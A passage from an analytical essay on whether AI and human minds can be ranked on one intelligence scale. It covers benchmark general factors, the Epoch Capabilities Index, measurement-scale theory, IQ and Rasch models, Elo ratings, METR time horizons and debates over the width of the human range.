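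In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed a much larger sample and found one dominant factor. They described it as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little sign of an ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. In the same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto linked summary scores of this kind to the computing power used to train the models. In 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Krakauer's own analysis also found one dominant dimension.

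| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These shares are higher than the human ones, but they don't show that machines have more of a general ability than people do. Using fewer tests inflates the share. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 60 per cent of the variance with five tests and 51 per cent with forty. Including a wide range of models also inflates it. Mental tests given to a mixed group of children aged four to sixteen would show a very strong general factor, because older children do better at nearly everything. A sample of AI models from several years is mixed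 in a similar way.

Krakauer's lower figure corrects for this. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analysed only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in scores on individual benchmarks. The remaining differences still correlated across benchmarks at 0.71 on average, so steady progress can't be the whole explanation. But release date is a poor stand-in for the amount of training. Companies often release a large and a small version of a model at about the same time, and the large one usually does better at most things.

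He also argues that models are becoming more specialised beneath the general factor, but his evidence for this is weaker. Once he removes the factor, most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. However, the component he removes weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and their average correlation must be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. He also reports that the first component's share falls to 64 per cent among models released since September 2024, but he acknowledges that the four models behind this figure are too few to confirm it.

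Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a larger collection of benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounts for about half the variance in scores, which is close to the general factor's share in people. The analysis fills gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that rank high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this description as Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and the five highest-ranking models were all versions of Claude.

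### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average wouldn't work, because hardly any model has taken all the tests and older tests have become too easy to tell new models apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with a method similar to one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, with this formula:

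expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The model's expected score is 50 per cent when C equals D and approaches 100 per cent as C rises further above D. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles, which has a steeper one.

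Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. If a model scores 90 per cent on the old one and 50 per cent on the new one, its capability is 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is 22 points harder. A later model that scores 90 per cent on the new benchmark is 22 points more capable than the earlier model, even if nobody has run it on the old benchmark. Real scores never agree perfectly, so the calculation finds the values that best fit them all and gives an uncertainty range for each model's result.

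The index uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. A model qualifies if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 per cent. The scale is arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index's formula assumes a general factor, so the evidence for one is how well the formula fits the scores, not the existence of the index. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, and that they wanted to see how far such a simple assumption would get them. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The formula accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but 71 per cent on those with more than 25.

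The errors in these predictions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a benchmark involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better on mathematics than its general score would predict.

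### Why the scores move together

Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in ordinary text, yet they outdid specialised programs at many language tasks.

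Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that the large sums developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could still improve other skills.

Benchmark scores correlate partly because some benchmarks are similar. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Most of the correlation therefore remains when the benchmarks cover different subjects. Epoch AI also warns that these figures are higher when the models come from a wide range of dates.

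The choice of models matters at least as much. Nearly all the models in these samples are general-purpose language models, which companies train by similar methods on overlapping text. A chess engine would get close to zero on almost every benchmark, yet it plays chess better than any person. Adding a few hundred specialised programs to the sample would weaken the general factor considerably. The AI factor describes differences among similar models, much as human g describes differences among people.

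People provide a better test, since they are clearly general and not members of that family. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people to the data, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people solve almost all of ARC-AGI's puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the reverse pattern, and no single index can fit both. To put people and models on one scale, the researchers had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

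They then replaced the single capability score with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long multi-step tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. This version was much better at predicting scores that hadn't been used to fit it. By its estimates for late August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on long tasks, and probably ahead of average people but behind experts on abstract puzzles. These positions are uncertain, because only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available and the researchers had to add assumptions about who should outrank whom. In four of the ten runs, the best models were below the average person on puzzles. The case against a single index doesn't depend on these estimates, since the raw scores already rank people and models in opposite orders.

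### The uneven profile of late-2026 models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, has been tested on many kinds of task. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that each score OpenAI published is "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much work the model does before it answers. The published scores on two benchmarks may therefore come from different settings.

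OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra got 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations, but 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models.

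The human comparison for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not choose for their skill at puzzles. On 96 per cent of the levels, Astra with the more favourable harness needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This is only weak evidence of how it would do against people who are good at such games.

Astra scored lower on computer use than on puzzles. OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between Astra's two scores doesn't prove that it is worse at using computers than at solving puzzles, because OSWorld may be the harder test. Comparing the two skills would require people's scores on both tests.

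Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, measured how often models that don't answer a factual question correctly give a wrong answer instead of saying they don't know. This hallucination rate was 51 per cent for Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files, Astra gained about 90 points on an Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A lead of that size means winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons, but it doesn't show how often either model's work would satisfy a client. Astra was better than the older model at analysis but worse at presentation.

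### Tasks unlike the tests

A high general score predicts some results outside the benchmarks used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scores measure something general, but most of the tasks used to measure time horizons involve software, which the benchmarks also cover well.

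Scores on abstract puzzles seem to be a worse guide. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with users' preferences and with performance on practical tasks, such as extracting names from text. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better on the practical tasks or in users' preferences. This is evidence against treating one kind of puzzle as a measure of intelligence, but it matters less for an index built from dozens of tests.

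A more demanding check is to give models an unfamiliar task and see whether they improve with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested leading models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. The models had the rulebook and could take notes, but they showed almost no improvement after playing the opening part of the game up to 30 times. An experienced human player scored 20 out of 21, far more than any model.

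Epoch AI expected many beginners to do worse than the models on a first attempt at the game, and newer models started from somewhat higher scores than those of a year earlier. But the models kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few different decks. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 points, though a more detailed guide later helped more. It would have been hard to predict from the models' high general scores that they would fail to learn.

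By October, Epoch AI had reported that Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers have since banned. Finding such a card is a success, and a good human player might look for one too, but it doesn't show that Astra had learned to play the rest of the game well.

Other gaps have closed quickly. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Six months later, Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the standard harness. According to Epoch AI, leading models could barely beat the strategy card game Slay the Spire some months ago, but they now win more than 90 per cent of games on the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent on the hardest. In the contingent world, each such gain has to come from specific work on that kind of task. Even then, Epoch AI would expect broad improvement for as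 long as developers can afford the data and computing power to train models on one skill after another.

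## What "twice as smart" could mean

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all minds by intelligence, the single-scale argument's second premise, that distances and multiples on the scale mean something, would still need separate support. "Twice as smart as Einstein" makes sense only on a scale with meaningful ratios, and most scales that psychologists use do not have them.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

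A British scientific committee had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure sensations such as loudness, and its members could not agree on what measurement was. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who studied hearing, answered in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, and he sorted scales by how far one can change their numbers without losing information.

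An ordinal scale only ranks things. On the usual scale of mineral hardness, each mineral can scratch the ones below it, with talc at 1 and diamond at 10. Squaring the numbers would lose no information, because the order would stay the same. So the scale gives no reason to call diamond ten times as hard as talc.

On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, but the zero is a convention. Stevens's example is temperature in degrees Celsius. To convert it to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. Air that warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius warms from 50 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the number doubles on one scale and rises by 36 per cent on the other. Comparisons between differences hold on both scales, so warming from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice as much warming as from 10 to 20, whichever scale we use. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* gives the standard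 example of misusing such a scale, which is to infer that one place is twice as hot as another.

A ratio scale has a true zero, and only its unit is arbitrary. Two kilograms of flour have twice the mass of one, and converting to pounds doesn't change that. Temperature can also be measured on a ratio scale, starting at absolute zero, about 273 degrees below zero Celsius. On that scale, air at 20 degrees Celsius is only 3.5 per cent hotter than air at 10. Durations form a ratio scale too, but dates form an interval scale, so the year 2000 was not twice the year 1000.

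Some statisticians dislike this classification. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it to design statistical software. Their objection is about how to analyse data, and it doesn't imply that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought psychologists could usefully try to make them approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because the traits that psychologists measure usually vary little compared with how far everyone is from zero. That is a good reason when comparing people with one another, but calling something "twice as smart as Einstein" requires knowing where zero is.

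### IQ scores

An IQ score is based on a person's rank among people of the same age. The test's publisher gives the test to a sample of people, ranks their results, and assigns scores that form a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of people their age gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7 per cent gets 130.

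The publisher could have chosen other numbers. Psychologists also use T-scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An IQ of 160 corresponds to a T-score of 90, so the same answers give a score 1.6 times the average on the IQ scale and 1.8 times the average on the T-score scale.

IQ scoring does not even show that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in ability. The 15 points from 100 to 115 cover 34 per cent of the population, while the 15 points from 130 to 145 cover about 2 per cent. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of Stevens's table that lists standard scores, which include IQ, as an interval scale with a question mark.

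IQ began as a ratio. Early testers divided a child's mental age by her actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who did as well as an average twelve-year-old had a mental age twice her actual age, and so an IQ of 200. This method doesn't work far into adulthood because average test performance stops rising, so there is no age at which an ordinary person performs like Einstein.

On the modern scale, high scores describe how rare a person is:

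| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People with at least this score, on a perfect bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 320 | 14.7 | 1 in 2 × 10^48 |

We would need about nine times as many people as are now alive to expect one person with a score of 200. To expect one with a score of 320, "twice" 160, we would need roughly as many people as the Moon has atoms.

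An IQ of 320 doesn't describe a mind far beyond Einstein's, although these figures don't rule out such a mind. Publishers test a few thousand people at most, and a sample of 2,000 has only a 6 per cent chance of including anyone at 160. Higher up, the bell curve formula still produces numbers, but there are no people to check them against.

There is no known record of Einstein taking an IQ test. David Wechsler published the first adult test scored in this way in 1939, the year Einstein turned 60. People often say Einstein's IQ was 160, but that figure is a later guess, so any multiple of it is also a guess.

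The choice of zero point alone could change what "twice as smart as Einstein" means almost without limit. Suppose IQ points are equal steps of ability and Einstein was 60 points above average. If zero intelligence is 100 points below average, a mind twice as smart as Einstein is 160 points above him. If zero is 1,000 points below average, Einstein is only 6 per cent smarter than the average person, and a mind twice as smart as Einstein is 1,060 points above him.

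### Item response theory

Psychologists also have a method that uses more than ranks. Item response theory works much like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with people and test questions in place of AI models and benchmarks. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

Here θ is the person's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e on every question, so equal differences in ability have the same effect anywhere on the scale. This is the best argument for treating ability as an interval scale.

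*Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) rewrites the formula so that it also gives ratios. If a person's ability is rescored as e^θ and a question's difficulty as e^β, the odds of a correct answer are ability divided by difficulty. "Twice the ability" then means twice the odds of solving any given question.

This is a modest meaning of "twice as smart". If Einstein had a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, a mind with twice his ability would have an 18 per cent chance, and one with a thousand times his ability a 99 per cent chance. But if Einstein's chance were one in a million, even the mind with a thousand times his ability would fail 999 times in a thousand.

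Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, doesn't think anyone has justified using these numbers. The Rasch formula treats ability as a quantity, like mass, and he complains that psychologists assume this without testing it. When the formula fits a test badly, they drop the questions that don't fit or blame some other assumption, so a good fit afterwards is weak evidence that ability is a quantity. He cites cases in which the formula fitted answers to questions based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development, which puts abilities in order but gives them no amounts.

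In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell (2004) argues that if chance played no part in a person's answers, she would solve every question up to her level and none above it, so her answers would show only where she ranked. All the information about amounts of ability comes from an assumption about how chance errors are distributed. In other sciences, removing error makes a measurement more precise, but here it would leave only a ranking. In 2008 he compared this to an astronomer who thinks she sees planets around a star through a haze, and can't find them when the haze clears.

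Michell describes evidence that would help. From a ranking, we can expect an abler person to do better than a less able one on the same question, but we can't tell whether Ann, who is abler than Ben, does better on a hard question than he does on an easy one. If the formula is right, comparisons of this second kind must be consistent with one another. Suppose Ann does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 1, and Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Cal does on question 2. Then Ann must do at least as well on question 3 as Cal does on question 1. Michell also wants a psychological theory that explains why one problem takes exactly double the ability of another, and in 2008 he knew of none.

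Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh answered an earlier version of this criticism by arguing that no science can test its hypotheses one at a time. In their view, the data test the assumption that a trait is a quantity together with the model's other assumptions. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* objects that Michell's premises would rule out psychological measurement for ever, because no behaviour depends on one trait alone.

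These replies have some merit for tests of people, where the formula often predicts well, but they help much less in comparing Einstein with a machine. The Rasch formula requires that everyone find the same questions hard. People and AI models find different questions hard, as their opposite results on abstract puzzles and graduate-level science questions show. A machine's odds of success might be a million times Einstein's on long multiplication and a tenth of his on some other problem, so no single number would describe how many times smarter it was.

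### Chess ratings

In chess, an opponent takes the place of the question. Ord explains that Elo ratings derive from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every player a strength. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so a player with ten times the strength wins ten games for every one she loses, leaving draws aside. The rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted to match an older ranking system:

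Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. One player can have twice another's strength, as measured by these odds, but ratings can be meaningfully compared only by their difference. If a program "twice as good" as a champion rated 2,800 has twice his strength, its rating is about 2,920 and it wins two games for each one it loses. If it has twice his rating, 5,600, the odds are ten million to one.

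The choice of measure also changes the apparent shape of progress. Here is an invented program that gains 50 rating points a year:

| Year | Elo rating | Strength compared with year 0 | Chance of beating a player rated 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 2,400 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Its rating rises linearly, its strength grows exponentially, and its chance of winning barely changes after year 16, although all three columns describe the same games. Ord says papers have reported only linear progress in chess, in contrast with other fields, when they could equally well have called it exponential.

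### What survives a change of measure

Ord's answer to whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the measure. Suppose an AI's capability on one measure doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second, and grows eightfold in the third and sixteenfold in the fourth. Starting from 1, it rises to 2, 8, 64 and 1,024. If the pattern continues, this growth is faster than any exponential. A logarithmic measure that counts doublings gives 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 for the same progress, which is slower than exponential because each gain is a smaller percentage of the previous total.

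The choice of measure has less effect on whether growth becomes unbounded by a finite date. Suppose capability equals one divided by the number of years left before some date. It is 1 with a year left, 1,000 with about nine hours left and a million with about half a minute left, while its base-ten logarithm is 0, 3 and 6. The logarithm grows far more slowly, but it also passes every finite number before the date arrives, so the two measures are "similar" in Ord's sense.

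A chance of winning differs from both because it can't exceed 100 per cent. Ord's own example is a machine's average time between failures. If that time goes to infinity on a certain date, the machine's reliability only reaches 100 per cent, which is an achievement but not a paradox. He compares this with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations gave infinite values at a black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that these came from his choice of coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

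With AI, the danger is mistaking a narrow measure for a broad one. Ord suggests that a system with unlimited computing efficiency might still do poorly at work with no clear measure of quality, because much recent progress has relied on training with problems whose answers a computer can check.

Ord's surviving conclusion gives the single-scale argument less support than it might seem to, because it is about infinite growth, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field thinks capability will actually become infinite. He adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading that way unless we assume the form of the curve. A forecaster can avoid these problems by predicting when AI will first do a particular thing, such as run a laboratory for a year without help. That date doesn't depend on how we measure capability, and predicting it doesn't require ranking minds.

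### METR's time horizons

Saying that one model scores twice as high as another is easier to justify with the time horizon than with most AI measures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. Durations have a true zero, so a horizon of four hours of human work is twice a horizon of two.

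| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR tested it in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a fix that lowers the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR added Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In June, it called its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol not robust.

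Estimates of the trend also vary. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the period since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 per cent success.

GPT-5's horizon is about 61 times GPT-4's. This is a real ratio, and it matters in practice because a system that can finish half a day's work can do jobs that a system limited to a few minutes can't. But it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 61 times as intelligent. On a logarithmic scale, the same progress is about six doublings.

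Ord describes the horizon as somewhat like an average time between failures. As a rough illustration, suppose a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of a task. With a horizon of 16 hours, it completes each hour's worth 95.8 per cent of the time. To raise its horizon a thousandfold, to 16,000 hours, it would have to succeed 99.996 per cent of the time. An engineer could accurately call that either a thousandfold improvement or an increase of about four percentage points.

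According to Ord, a system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability, however long they were. That would not make it infinitely intelligent. It might still be unable to keep learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another system might solve much harder computer problems with much less computing power. METR could overcome the 16-hour limit by writing longer tasks, but Ord's objection would still apply.

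### Multiples of speed, cost and output

People who say "ten times smarter" may be talking about performance rather than intelligence itself. Programmers, for example, call an unusually productive colleague a "10x engineer" without supposing that anyone has measured her mind. Read this way, the phrase is loose but meaningful, because speed, cost, error rate and output all have true zeros and so can be compared as ratios. A machine can do ten times as much work as a person, or do the same work at a tenth of the cost.

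The same improvement can give different multiples depending on what is measured. On OpenAI's figures for the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra was nearly 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor, failed 20 per cent less often, and succeeded 1.1 times as often. Masayoshi Son's claim that AI a thousand times smarter than people was beyond doubt, however one defined it, can't be right for every definition. The predecessor already succeeded about two-thirds of the time, so that rate can't grow a thousandfold.

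A machine that outperforms a person by some multiple on one measure also won't necessarily do so on another. A machine that writes ten times as many reports as an analyst may produce no more good decisions, and one that checks contracts at a hundredth of the cost may catch the same number of errors. Using "twice as smart" loosely makes it easier to show that a machine works twice as fast and then assume that it achieves twice as much.

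Output is the most useful of these measures for predicting what AI will change. But if "ten times smarter" means "achieves ten times as much", the fourth premise, that more intelligence yields correspondingly more achievement, becomes true by definition. Test scores and computing power then cannot establish that a machine is ten times smarter. Anyone making the claim has to measure what the machine achieves in each field the claim covers, such as medicine or engineering.

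## How wide the human range is

The third premise of the single-scale argument is that people occupy a narrow band on a scale of intelligence that extends far above them. If so, AI should pass quickly through roughly human level. Supporters cite how similar human brains are to one another, while critics cite how long machines have taken to get from beginner to champion at particular tasks.

### The village idiot and Einstein

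In his 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky compared minds by the design of their brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some small genetic advantages, which he likened to tweaks to an engine, but the two men's brains differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

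Evolution took six or seven million years to get from the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans to us, whereas a single generation can include both a village idiot and an Einstein. If the work of building a mind is proportional to these differences in brain design, most of it is done by the time a machine matches the village idiot, and the rest should go very quickly. Scott Alexander made this inference in his example of an AI that reaches the level of an average person one day and Einstein's the next.

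Yudkowsky expected AI to cross the human range quickly, but he did not predict this in the essay, which contains no dates or rates of progress. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson later that year, he predicted that AI would at some point become far smarter than anything else around in weeks or hours, not years or decades. In 2025 he said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

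### Why similar brains can perform differently

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, argues that the similarity of human brains is very little evidence of how quickly AI will cross the human range. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that all have the same design. Some can reach a few hundred miles an hour, while others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Mending a tank takes only an afternoon, because the slow cars already contain nearly everything that makes the others fast. But someone who has built her own car from scratch, without much of what the yard's cars contain, may match the slowest of them and still be two centuries of work away from the fast ones.

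Einstein's brain could likewise be a better example of the same design. Grace's most extreme example is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than a dead person years ago, and nobody took that as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

Grace also explains why people would range from village idiot to genius whether the next improvement on the human brain's design was easy or nearly impossible. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. The balance between the two processes determines how much people differ in intelligence. The one exception she allows is that we could learn something about AI from this spread if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

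Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutations, but he complained on Slate Star Codex that this one leaves the original disparity in place, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. Grace can accept this, since her argument is about what engineers can infer from the disparity. By the same argument, her own side can't infer from large differences between people that progress through the human range must be slow.

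AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes evidence that would be more informative. For example, if people became much smarter just by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest that more computing power could greatly improve a machine's performance.

### Measuring the gap by performance

People differ widely in what they can do. AI Impacts cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Both the scientists and the entrants were probably well above average to begin with. AI Impacts suggests that, on such tasks, the range from mediocre to genius may be many times the range below mediocre, though it grants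 that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain some of the difference.

One contributor to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* thinks that training accounts for most of the range in human ability. A thousand years ago the median person couldn't read or do arithmetic, and schooling changed that without changing the design of the brain. He proposes comparing how quickly people and monkeys learn the same task. That would be a fairer test of Yudkowsky's claim about brains, but a machine meant to replace a trained engineer has to match her trained performance.

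Modest differences in ability can also produce large differences in output. Suppose a discovery depends on eight skills whose effects multiply, such as choosing a problem, designing an experiment and writing up the result. A scientist who is a third better than her colleague at each will produce ten times as much.

Alexander looked for a physical measure instead. The encephalization quotient compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. A chimpanzee's score is five times a mouse's, and a person's is three times a chimpanzee's, so the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger as a ratio. But it is smaller by subtraction, at 2 points compared with 5 between chimpanzee and person. Alexander wrote that he didn't know which way to look at it.

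He also considered brain volume, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men. He thought the largest of these brains differed from the smallest by about as much as the smallest differed from a chimpanzee's. This overstates the human range relative to the gap with chimpanzees. On his figures, the men differ by 450 cubic centimetres, but the smallest of their brains is 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimpanzee's. Volume is also a weak guide to intelligence, as he acknowledges.

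Alexander came to take seriously the possibility that Hofstadter was right and people are spread over most of the scale. He compared human intelligence to the size of whales. The size difference between two subspecies of blue whale is greater than that between an elephant and a bacterium, because whales evolved a body plan that could be enlarged and lived where being larger was an advantage.

If the human range is wide, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross it, which removes one reason to expect a sudden transition. But a wide range would also mean that evolution produced a huge increase in intelligence very quickly. This suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the design is right, which is a different reason to expect a sudden transition. Alexander compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

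### One model with two sets of labels

Some people say that Einstein was only slightly more intelligent than his colleagues, but that small differences in intelligence have large effects on science. Others say that he was vastly more intelligent and achieved proportionately more. These sound like rival theories, yet they can be the same theory with different numbers on the scale. Here is an invented example:

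| | Compact scale | Stretched scale | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average physicist | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Einstein | 103 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A machine | 106 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

On the compact scale, Einstein is 3 per cent above the average physicist, and each percentage point above the average multiplies discoveries by ten. On the stretched scale, he is a thousand times as intelligent as the average physicist, and discoveries are proportional to intelligence. The compact scale is related to the stretched one as a chess rating is to the playing strength behind it. Both predict the same number of discoveries from every mind, so no record of discoveries could help us choose between the scales.

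A distance measured on one scale can't be used on the other. A machine "ten times as far above the average physicist as Einstein was" would make about 10,000 discoveries on the stretched scale and 10^30 on the compact one. Someone who cites brain design to show that the human range is tiny, and then assumes that achievement grows in proportion to distance, has switched from the compact scale to the stretched one.

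The claim that the human range is narrow is testable only if something other than achievement sets the distances between minds. In 2008, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested measuring minds either by how much design effort they require or by how much they can accomplish. Yudkowsky agreed that his placement of Einstein was less obvious on a scale of accomplishment, but he didn't think the two scales would differ as much as his critics supposed. If design effort sets the distances, a narrow human range is one that engineers can cross with little work, and the history of AI provides some evidence on whether they can.

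### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts has recorded when machines matched human beginners at various tasks and when they matched the best humans.

| Task | From first attempt to beginner level | From beginner to top human level | Years in the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 4 to 5 years | about 1956 to 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | about 0 years | 1957 to 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | less than 19 years | before 1987 to 2017 | more than 30 |
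| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | about 0 years | 1998 to 2018 | about 20 |
| Naming the objects in photographs | more than 14 years | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

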